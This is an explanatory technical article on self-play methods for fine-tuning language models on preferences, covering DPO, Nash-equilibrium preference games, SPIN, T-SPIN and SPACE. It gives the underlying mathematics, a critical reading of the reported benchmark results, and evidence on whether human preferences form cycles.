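# Self-play methods for fine-tuning language models on preferences

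## What it means for a language model to play against itself

Self-play preference fine-tuning is a family of methods for improving a language model after its initial training. The model writes answers, a newer copy of the model trains against them, and the cycle repeats with the newer copy writing the next batch. Researchers describe this as a game between two versions of one model, and they use game theory to define when training has reached its goal. Most of the basic methods appeared between December 2023 and May 2024, as alternatives or additions to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT.

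### Policies, scores and DPO

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns each possible token a probability given the text before it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of that response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ for any prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Responses are sampled at random from the policy, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

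Training on preferences usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model to make those responses as likely as possible. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the examples, so SFT trains the model to imitate them. It does not use comparisons showing that one answer is better than another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

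To turn comparisons into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a single score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, wherever on the scale the two scores lie. RLHF fits a second network, the reward model, to a pile of human comparisons, and then trains the policy to maximize

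$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

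Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the score gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The constant is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences of scores, it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

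$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the one it rejected, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $h_\theta(y)$ is the score the model implicitly gives a response, leaving out the constant that canceled. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the most weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

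Original DPO trains once on a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO samples new responses from the current model, has a judge label them, trains on them, and repeats. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao et al., 2024) notes that versions differ in whether the reference policy stays at the SFT model or is updated to the model from the latest round. Iterative DPO is already close to self-play, but treating training as a game gives the repetition a different purpose.

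### The preference game

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and a judge compares them in pairs. In this invented example, each cell gives the probability that the judge prefers the row's response to the column's.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would put C on top, since C wins 60% of its contests with the other two on average and A and B win only 45%. A policy that chased the score would answer C every time, and would lose to B six times in ten. (How often real judges produce such cycles is an empirical question.)

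The preference game drops the scores and works with the table directly. Each of two players picks a policy. The payoff, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it, is the expected win rate of one policy over the other:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers a response sampled from policy $\pi$ to one sampled from policy $\pi'$ for the same randomly drawn prompt. The first player receives this win rate and the second receives one minus it, so the game is constant-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this game, a policy that maximizes its worst-case win rate, $\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$, forms an equilibrium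 with a copy of itself.

For the table above, the equilibrium policy answers A one time in six, B half the time and C one time in three. Its win rate against A is $\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.3)+\tfrac13(0.8)=0.5$, and its win rates against B and C are also 0.5. B gets the largest share because it is the only response that beats C, even though its average record is no better than A's.

The answer of one half does not depend on the particular numbers. No policy can guarantee its player more than half, because the opponent could copy it, and a policy wins exactly half the time against its own copy. The opponent also cannot hold the first player below half with any fixed policy, because the first player could copy that policy. Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that, when players may randomize, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player.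 Both must therefore be one half.

It follows that an unbeaten policy always exists. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proved this for arbitrary pairwise preferences and named the solution the von Neumann winner. The proof requires policies that can randomize, as language models already do. If one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner gives that response every time.

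The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this point. For a policy $\pi$ that faces its own copy, the gap is

$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which works out as twice the best rival's win rate, minus one. In the example, always answering A has a gap of 0.6 (C beats it 80% of the time), always answering B 0.4, and always answering C 0.2. An even mix of all three has a gap of about 0.13, and the equilibrium has a gap of zero. Nobody can search through every rival to a real language model, so outside toy problems the gap lives mostly in theorems, and experimenters report win rates against a few chosen opponents.

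Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model is enough for a two-player game. The game looks identical from either side, so two players that start from the same policy and use the same learning rule face the same loss and make the same update in every round. They stay identical throughout training, which makes the second copy redundant. In practice, a trainer can sample several responses from one model, have the judge compare every pair, and use the share of comparisons each response wins as its reward. This avoids the memory use of a second model and the instability of training two networks against each other.

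### What "at least half against every rival" promises

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Munos and colleagues count a policy as winning if it takes at least half of the comparisons, so a tie is enough. Swamy and colleagues describe raters split evenly between two answers and object that a tiny error in a reward model may lead the policy to give everyone the same one. They are right about the reward model, but if the split is exactly even, every policy ties with every other, so always giving the same answer is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium requires varied answers when the preferences form a cycle, as in the table, but not in general.

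An unbeaten policy doesn't necessarily win by a lot. Against a rival that always answers A, the equilibrium policy wins half the time, while a policy that always answers C wins 80%. Many benchmarks report a win rate against one fixed model, so an exploitable policy like the second one can score higher than the equilibrium policy.

The payoff is also an average over prompts. If policies could change their behavior on one prompt without affecting the others, an equilibrium policy would have to be unbeaten on every prompt, because a rival could copy it everywhere else and beat it on the prompt where it was weak. Networks cannot always make such isolated changes because they share parameters across prompts. A trainer can therefore hope only for a policy that does well on average, over the training prompts and against rivals that the same network could represent.

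The largest limit is that the equilibrium depends on the judge's preferences. Munos and colleagues interpret $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers $y$, but during training the number usually comes from a preference model or from a language model prompted to pick the better answer. The unbeaten policy will write long answers if the judge favors them, and it may make many confident mistakes if the judge often picks answers that contain them, even when the duality gap is zero. Accuracy, safety and usefulness count only as far as they affect the judge's choices. Swamy and colleagues concede that even a faithful model of human raters would leave some raters unhappy.

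### Two branches

Two rather different projects share the name of self-play.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does not require a judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced the method, which starts from an SFT model and reuses that model's training examples. The previous version of the model answers the prompts, and the new version learns to distinguish those answers from the reference demonstrations. The loss is much like DPO's, with the demonstration always treated as the winner. In theory, training converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations.

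A preference game needs prompts and a judge, but no example responses. Two copies of the model respond to the same prompt, and the judge picks the response it prefers. The aim is to train a model that no opponent beats.

The difference matters when the model writes a better answer than the demonstration. SPIN still treats the model's answer as the loser because it labels answers only by their source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human data limits performance. A preference game would reward the better answer if the judge recognized it, but would also reward a worse answer that the judge mistakenly preferred. SPIN avoids that risk because it has no judge. It therefore suits cases where good demonstrations are available but no judge is trustworthy, while a preference game can work without demonstrations if the judge is good.

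### Where the methods came from

Self-play is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing itself in the 1950s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon the same way in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero made the idea famous in 2017. The rules of those games determine who wins, but no such rules exist for comparing two answers to a question, so a judge has to decide which is better.

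The treatment of pairwise preferences comes from another line of work. In the dueling-bandits problem, which Dudík and colleagues credit to Yue and others in 2009, a learner repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. The problem was motivated by web search, where users' clicks indicate which of two rankings is better more reliably than they indicate how good either one is. Most early work assumed that one option beats all the others. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption and used the von Neumann winner as the solution instead. Swamy and colleagues trace the same solution, under the name minimax winner, to 1960s voting theory.

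*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits Wang and others with first bringing this game into RLHF, in 2023. In December of that year, Munos and colleagues published a version with a KL penalty and tried it on text summarization. SPIN and the method of Swamy and colleagues both appeared in January 2024. Several related methods, including Direct Nash Optimization, REBEL and IPO-MD, appeared over the next few months, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) published *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* in May.

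Two methods share the name Self-Play Preference Optimization, which causes a good deal of confusion. Swamy and colleagues introduced the first, abbreviated SPO, and Wu and colleagues the second, abbreviated SPPO. Both aim at the equilibrium of the same game, without a KL penalty in the payoff, and for single responses both start from the same idealized update. But SPO is a general scheme for tasks with many steps. It relies on standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Swamy and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models. SPPO is a method for fine-tuning language models and replaces the reinforcement learning with a regression, so a result for one method is not evidence about the other. Wu and colleagues say that they developed SPPO independently and chose the extra letter to keep the two apart.

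Anyone running self-play training must first decide whether to trust demonstrations or a judge. If they use a judge, they must then determine whether its preferences form cycles that a single score would miss, and whether the equilibrium is worth aiming for, with or without a KL penalty in the game. The practical choices of opponent, loss and prompts come next. The last step, checking that the reported gain is real, is the easiest to skimp on.

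## Training on demonstrations alone with SPIN

Chen and colleagues observed that after SFT, a model still writes worse answers than the demonstrations it trained on, and that more SFT on the same examples helps little. They designed SPIN to use those worse answers as training data.

One round has four steps.

1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes one response $y'$ to each prompt $x$ in the demonstration set.
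2. The trainer pairs each $y'$ with the demonstration $y$ for the same prompt and labels the demonstration as the winner. Nobody compares the two.
3. A new model, $\pi_\theta$, starts with the weights of $\pi_t$ and trains on these pairs with a logistic loss.
4. The trained weights become $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes the responses for the next round.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

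Each log-ratio measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of the round. The loss falls when the demonstration's log-ratio rises relative to that of the model's own response. This can happen even when both responses become less probable, which causes problems later.

### Two players and one network

Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a game. The main player is a function $f$ that should be high for demonstrations $y$ and low for responses $y'$ from $\pi_t$, so it is chosen to maximize the average of $f(x,y)-f(x,y')$. Under that objective alone, $f$ could grow without limit. The logistic loss prevents this because it flattens out once a pair is well separated.

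The opponent is a policy meant to produce responses that the main player can't distinguish from the demonstrations. It maximizes the average of $f$ over its own responses, minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. This is the penalized objective of RLHF with $f$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form: $\pi_t(y\mid x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$, divided by a normalizing constant.

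In general, there may be no network that can represent the opponent's solution. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only functions of the form $f=\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. Substituting this into the opponent's solution gives exactly $\pi_\theta$. The network just trained as the main player is therefore already the best opponent, so SPIN copies its weights instead of running a second optimization.

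Since $\log(1+e^{-z})=-\log\sigma(z)$, the result is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. An engineer with a working DPO trainer can run SPIN by changing the data and resetting the reference each round. The labels mean different things in the two methods, because DPO fits a Bradley-Terry model to a judge's choices, whereas SPIN's classifier estimates how much more common a response is among the demonstrations than among the model's own outputs. SPIN's theory also allows other convex, decreasing losses, such as the hinge loss, but these don't produce the DPO loss.

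### Where exact training would end

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper describes when the process stops. It assumes that the loss is convex and decreasing with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the demonstration distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ exactly. It has two halves:

- If $\pi_t=\pi_{\text{data}}$, the current weights are a global minimum of the loss for any $\lambda\ge 0$, so training can stay where it is.
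- If $\pi_t\neq\pi_{\text{data}}$, there is an appropriately chosen $\lambda$ for which the current weights are not a global minimum.

The second half of the result is weaker than the paper's summary, which says that the process stops only when $\pi_t$ equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The proof shows that the loss is lower at $\pi_{\text{data}}$ than at $\pi_t$ when $\lambda$ is small enough. It doesn't guarantee this for the $\lambda$ a trainer picks, and it doesn't show that repeated rounds approach $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

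Theorem 5.4 is more informative. For the logistic loss, if training finds the exact minimum and the network can represent it, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which appear in the demonstrations in proportions $(0.7, 0.3)$ and in the model's current output in proportions $(0.4, 0.6)$. The ratios of data to model are 1.75 and 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the old probabilities cancel and the model matches the data's $(0.7, 0.3)$ in one round. With $\lambda=2$, each new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the old probability and the data's, which gives about $(0.555, 0.445)$, a little over halfway to the data's proportions.

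Chen and colleagues conclude that the process "naturally converges" to the data. Whether it does depends on $\lambda$, as one more line of algebra shows. Take logarithms and subtract $\log\pi_{\text{data}}$ from both sides:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_{\text{data}}}=\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{data}}}+\text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every response to a prompt and only keeps the probabilities summing to one. Each exact round multiplies the model's log-ratio to the data by $1-1/\lambda$. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means $\lambda>\tfrac12$. At exactly one half, the model jumps back and forth between two distributions forever. Below one half, every round overshoots by more than the last.

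The appendix to the SPIN paper uses $\beta$ for this parameter and gives its value as 0.1 for most of training, which makes the factor $-9$. In the two-response example, one exact round at $\lambda=0.1$ would put 99.9995% of the probability on the first response, and the next round would put an even larger share on the second. Chen and colleagues raise the parameter to 5.0 only in the last round, where the factor is 0.8.

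Real runs stop far short of the minimum, so they don't behave like this. Chen and colleagues train for two epochs (passes through the data) per round, at a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ that later drops to $10^{-7}$. The short training therefore keeps the model stable in the early rounds, and the convergence theory does little to explain why those rounds help.

### The original experiment

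The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's responses, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000. They tested each model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six benchmarks covering school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and commonsense reasoning. They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten.

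| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| Gain over previous round | | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.46 | 6.65 | 6.78 | |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total rise, while MMLU fell by about a point. Chen and colleagues read the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. That may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round on and raised $\lambda$ fifty-fold in the fourth. Both changes make the model take smaller steps, which would reduce the gains whether or not it was near a limit.

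The main evidence for SPIN comes from two comparisons. One more epoch of SFT on the full UltraChat set lowered the leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23, so the gain doesn't seem to come from seeing the demonstrations again. The same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge, scored 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. But the DPO model trained once on a fixed set of pairs, while SPIN generated new responses every round. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of repeated rounds, and iterative DPO would have been a fairer baseline.

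Generating new responses for each round seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's pairs, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and further training did not match a second round with new responses. The whole procedure took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, most of it for training.

Every "human" response in the SPIN experiment came from a stronger chatbot, although Chen and colleagues use the phrase "human-annotated data" throughout. As they note in describing the experiment, the data came from UltraChat, which consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models. SPIN didn't use that chatbot as a judge, but the experiment still transfers its behavior to a smaller model. It doesn't show that a model can improve this much from text that people wrote.

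In the sample outputs, the model learned to copy a disclaimer from the demonstrations, but not always to leave out figures as they did. Asked how commuters travel in Southampton, the SFT model invented exact percentages, while the demonstration began with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data. After one round of SPIN, the model gave a similar disclaimer and a description without numbers. For a question about the economy of Horsham, another English town, the demonstration gave no figures. The model after the third round opened with the disclaimer but then gave growth rates to one decimal place, which it attributed to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC.

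### What the negative samples add

SFT and SPIN have the same ideal endpoint, but only SPIN needs generated responses to reach it. This raises the question of what those responses contribute as the losing half of each pair.

At the very start of a round, the answer is nothing on average. When $\pi_\theta$ still equals $\pi_t$, the gradient of the logistic SPIN loss is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)]\Big).$$

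The first average is the SFT gradient. The second is zero. A distribution's probabilities always sum to one, so changing the model cannot, to first order, raise the average log-probability of its own samples. SPIN therefore starts in the same direction as SFT.

The two part ways once the model has moved. If the loss were a straight line instead of a logistic curve, minimizing it would amount to minimizing

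$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is the SFT objective, and the second rewards divergence from the model from the previous iteration. The logistic loss keeps this divergence from growing without bound, but training still pushes the model away from its own mistakes. SFT raises the probability of good text without specifying which other responses should become less likely, while SPIN lowers the probability of responses the model actually generates.

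A small $\lambda$ makes that push overshoot the data. In the two-response example, the exact solution at $\lambda=0.1$ looks nothing like the data, because it gives almost all the probability to whichever response is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's output. SPIN may therefore help partly by amplifying the differences between a strong chatbot's writing and a weak one's, which doesn't require the model to match the data. This would fit the large early gains, though nobody has tested it directly.

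The size of SPIN's advantage over SFT is less clear than the original comparison suggests. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from the same model and found that further SFT on the full 200,000 dialogues raised the average over ten benchmarks from 38.56 to 42.01, and GSM8K from 25.85 to 42.25. Chen and colleagues had seen GSM8K fall by about a point after one extra epoch. Wang and colleagues trained for two, but that alone hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 16 points.

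In these newer tests, SPIN's best round of five averaged 41.14, below SFT on all the data. That comparison favors SFT, because SPIN used only 50,000 demonstrations. SFT on the same 50,000 averaged 40.65, about half a point below SPIN's best round. Someone with plenty of demonstrations should probably try SFT on all of them, and tune it properly, before spending compute on generating responses for SPIN.

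### Why later rounds can make the model worse

Chen and colleagues stopped after four rounds, while the average score was still rising. Two later papers, both led by Yibo Wang, ran SPIN for five rounds and found that the average peaked and then fell. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes T-SPIN as a replacement, and *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one adapted from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method. Both papers use 50,000 UltraChat examples and start from either zephyr-7b-sft-full or the original Mistral-7B, which had no SFT. Each paper averages scores over ten benchmarks, but the two sets of benchmarks differ, so the averages in the top and bottom halves of this table aren't directly comparable.

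| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
| Zephyr | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
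| Zephyr | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| Mistral | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

Both papers attribute the problem to a vanishing training signal. As the model improves, its responses come to resemble the demonstrations. When a response is identical to its demonstration, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and provides no gradient.

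This is correct for identical texts, but a model that matches the data distribution exactly would still usually write a different answer from the one in the data set. In that situation, the logistic SPIN loss still has its minimum at the data distribution, by the first half of Theorem 5.2, and any other distribution has a strictly higher loss. The formula that *SPACE* prints for SPIN makes the problem look more serious than it is, because it subtracts one loss from another, whereas SPIN takes the loss of a difference. The printed formula would become constant once the distributions matched.

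A milder version of the diagnosis is more plausible. Near the optimum, the labels carry almost no information, since either text in a pair could about as easily be the demonstration or the generated response. Each pair still produces a gradient, and these gradients cancel only on average. With one demonstration and one generated response per prompt, a large network can also keep lowering its loss by memorizing which text was which. Training then fits noise. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern averages over the full distributions.

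#### T-SPIN

T-SPIN adds a third text to each pair, a response $y_0$ from the model as it was before the first round. The new loss asks for the demonstration to beat the current response, and for the current response to beat the original one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

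The second comparison still provides a training signal when the first has weakened. Wang and colleagues also removed the reference policy, because SPIN's reward measures the change in a response's probability relative to that policy, while generation depends on the probability itself. In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the training examples combined a higher reward with a lower log-likelihood, and on average the demonstrations became less likely than the model's own responses.

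The ablations partly support both changes. T-SPIN did worse in every round when the reference was put back. Removing the third text lowered the final average on Zephyr from 43.47 to 41.79, but training didn't collapse. The average dipped in the second round and then rose slowly until the end, even though the loss still depended only on the gap between two responses. This suggests that a vanishing gap isn't enough by itself to ruin training.

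Removing the reference also creates a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. In the first round, $\beta$ is zero and $\alpha$ is one, so by the reasoning behind Theorem 5.4, the exact solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If the starting model already matched the data, this solution would be a uniform distribution over every possible string. Short training prevents this in practice, as with SPIN's small $\lambda$, but T-SPIN lacks SPIN's one guarantee, which is that a model that already matches the data stays unchanged.

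#### SPACE

SPACE keeps the reference policy and drops the pairing. It treats each text separately and trains the model to classify it as a demonstration or a generated response. With equal numbers of both, and with $r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))+\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big].$$

SPIN's loss can fall even when the demonstration and the generated text both become less likely, as long as the generated text's probability falls more. Wang and colleagues observed this in SPIN's first round, where the gap between the two widened while the demonstrations became less likely. SPACE directly penalizes a drop in the demonstrations' probability, and in the same round its demonstrations became more likely. This seems to explain SPACE's improvement over SPIN better than the vanishing signal does, because the experiment measured how likely the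 demonstrations were.

The theorems for SPACE show that the exact minimum of its loss is the data distribution and that a model already at that distribution stays there. These are advantages over SPIN at $\lambda=0.1$, but not at $\lambda=1$, where, by Theorem 5.4, SPIN also reaches the data distribution in a single exact round. An obvious experiment would be to run SPIN at $\lambda=1$ and see how much of the instability remains.

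SPACE can also use more generated responses than demonstrations. Using three per demonstration raised the first-round average on Mistral from 50.18 to 51.25, but this advantage disappeared by the third round. Each round also took 11.3 hours on eight H100 GPUs, instead of about four hours.

#### How large the improvements are

On Zephyr, much of SPACE's lead comes from running SPIN for too many rounds. After three rounds, the two methods are 0.21 points apart. If a trainer checked each round on held-out tasks and kept SPIN's best model, that model would be 0.75 points behind SPACE's best. On Mistral, the gap between the two methods' best models is 3.1 points, which is harder to dismiss, though SPIN was designed to start from a model that had already been through SFT.

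T-SPIN's best average on Zephyr is 2.33 points above SPIN's. About 70% of that gap comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether a response follows mechanical instructions such as a minimum word count. The starting model scored 2.76% on IFEval, which is remarkably low for a model trained on dialogues, so part of the gain may be recovery from a badly suited prompt format.

The SPIN results in the two papers also give some idea of the noise. For the third round on Zephyr, the papers report identical scores on all eight benchmarks they share, which suggests that the scores come from the same trained model. By the fifth round, the IFEval score is 22.88 in one paper and 11.75 in the other. This 11-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than most of the differences between methods, and neither paper's results tables give a spread over repeated runs. Both papers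 show a fall after the third round on Zephyr, but these are not two independent confirmations.

Other fixes keep the same loss. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) adds a second KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. This is equivalent to replacing the reference $\pi_t$ with a geometric mixture proportional to $\pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ between zero and one. The penalty limits how far the model can move in a bad round, but it also pulls the model back toward its starting point when the demonstrations are better. According to Wang and colleagues, a method by Yang and others filters the generated responses before training on them.

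### The ceiling

Even a perfectly stable version of SPIN could not train a model to outperform its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a target that changes during training could overcome it. The convergence proof for SPACE makes the limit explicit, since it guarantees that the model converges to the demonstration distribution, including any errors in it.

In the original experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model from SPIN's fourth round with DPO on the 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. The leaderboard average rose from 63.16 to 64.05. TruthfulQA rose from 54.90 to 60.07, after three rounds of SPIN in which it had not passed 55.17. The comparisons contained information that the demonstrations lacked or that SPIN had not extracted from them.

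## Do preferences form cycles, and can the judge represent them?

Researchers who propose preference games usually justify them by pointing to cycles, which no single score can represent. If cycles are rare, a game has much less advantage over an ordinary reward model. Developers can check for cycles before training with a few thousand calls to the judge. The number of cycles isn't enough to decide whether to use a game, because a cycle can come from one person's inconsistent choices, from disagreement among people who are each consistent, or from an AI judge's errors and shifting criteria.

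### Cycles in noisy choices

Someone who compares the same two responses many times won't always pick the same one, so researchers define preference by frequency. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking methods, credits Block and Marschak with the usual definition, that a chooser prefers A to B if they pick A at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. A cycle violates this requirement. Strong stochastic transitivity further requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both requirements because the score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

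Preferences can satisfy the weak rule and still break the strong one. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. There is no cycle, because A beats both of the others. But B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, even though A usually beats B. Treating the problem as a game can therefore give a better result than fitting a score, even without cycles.

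A cycle can also be harmless. If one response beats all the others, cycles among the rest don't change the best answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle must exist whenever no response beats all the others, but not the reverse. Therefore, only cycles among the best responses matter for training.

### People who contradict themselves

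The classic evidence for cycles in one person's choices comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered students pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize shrank. When the odds were close, some students ignored the difference and took the bigger prize. But when they compared the gambles at the two ends of the series, the difference was too large to ignore and they took the safer one, which completed a cycle. Tversky had selected these students in a trial session because they seemed likely to choose this way, so his results don't show how common the behavior is.

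Later researchers asked how many apparent cycles are noise. A person who is almost indifferent among three gambles will sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A by chance. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most such data are compatible with transitive preferences that vary from one choice to the next. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites Regenwetter's work for the finding that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

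Whether a person's preferences count as intransitive depends on the test. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a study of the same name, object that the original study identified intransitive people with a numerical index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassify the participants with two established tests. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, checks whether the options a person chooses more often in each pair form a cycle. The second assumes that a person draws a complete, transitive ranking at random each time they choose. A person who alternates between several transitive rankings fits the second model but can fail the first test, because their most frequent choices can still form a cycle.

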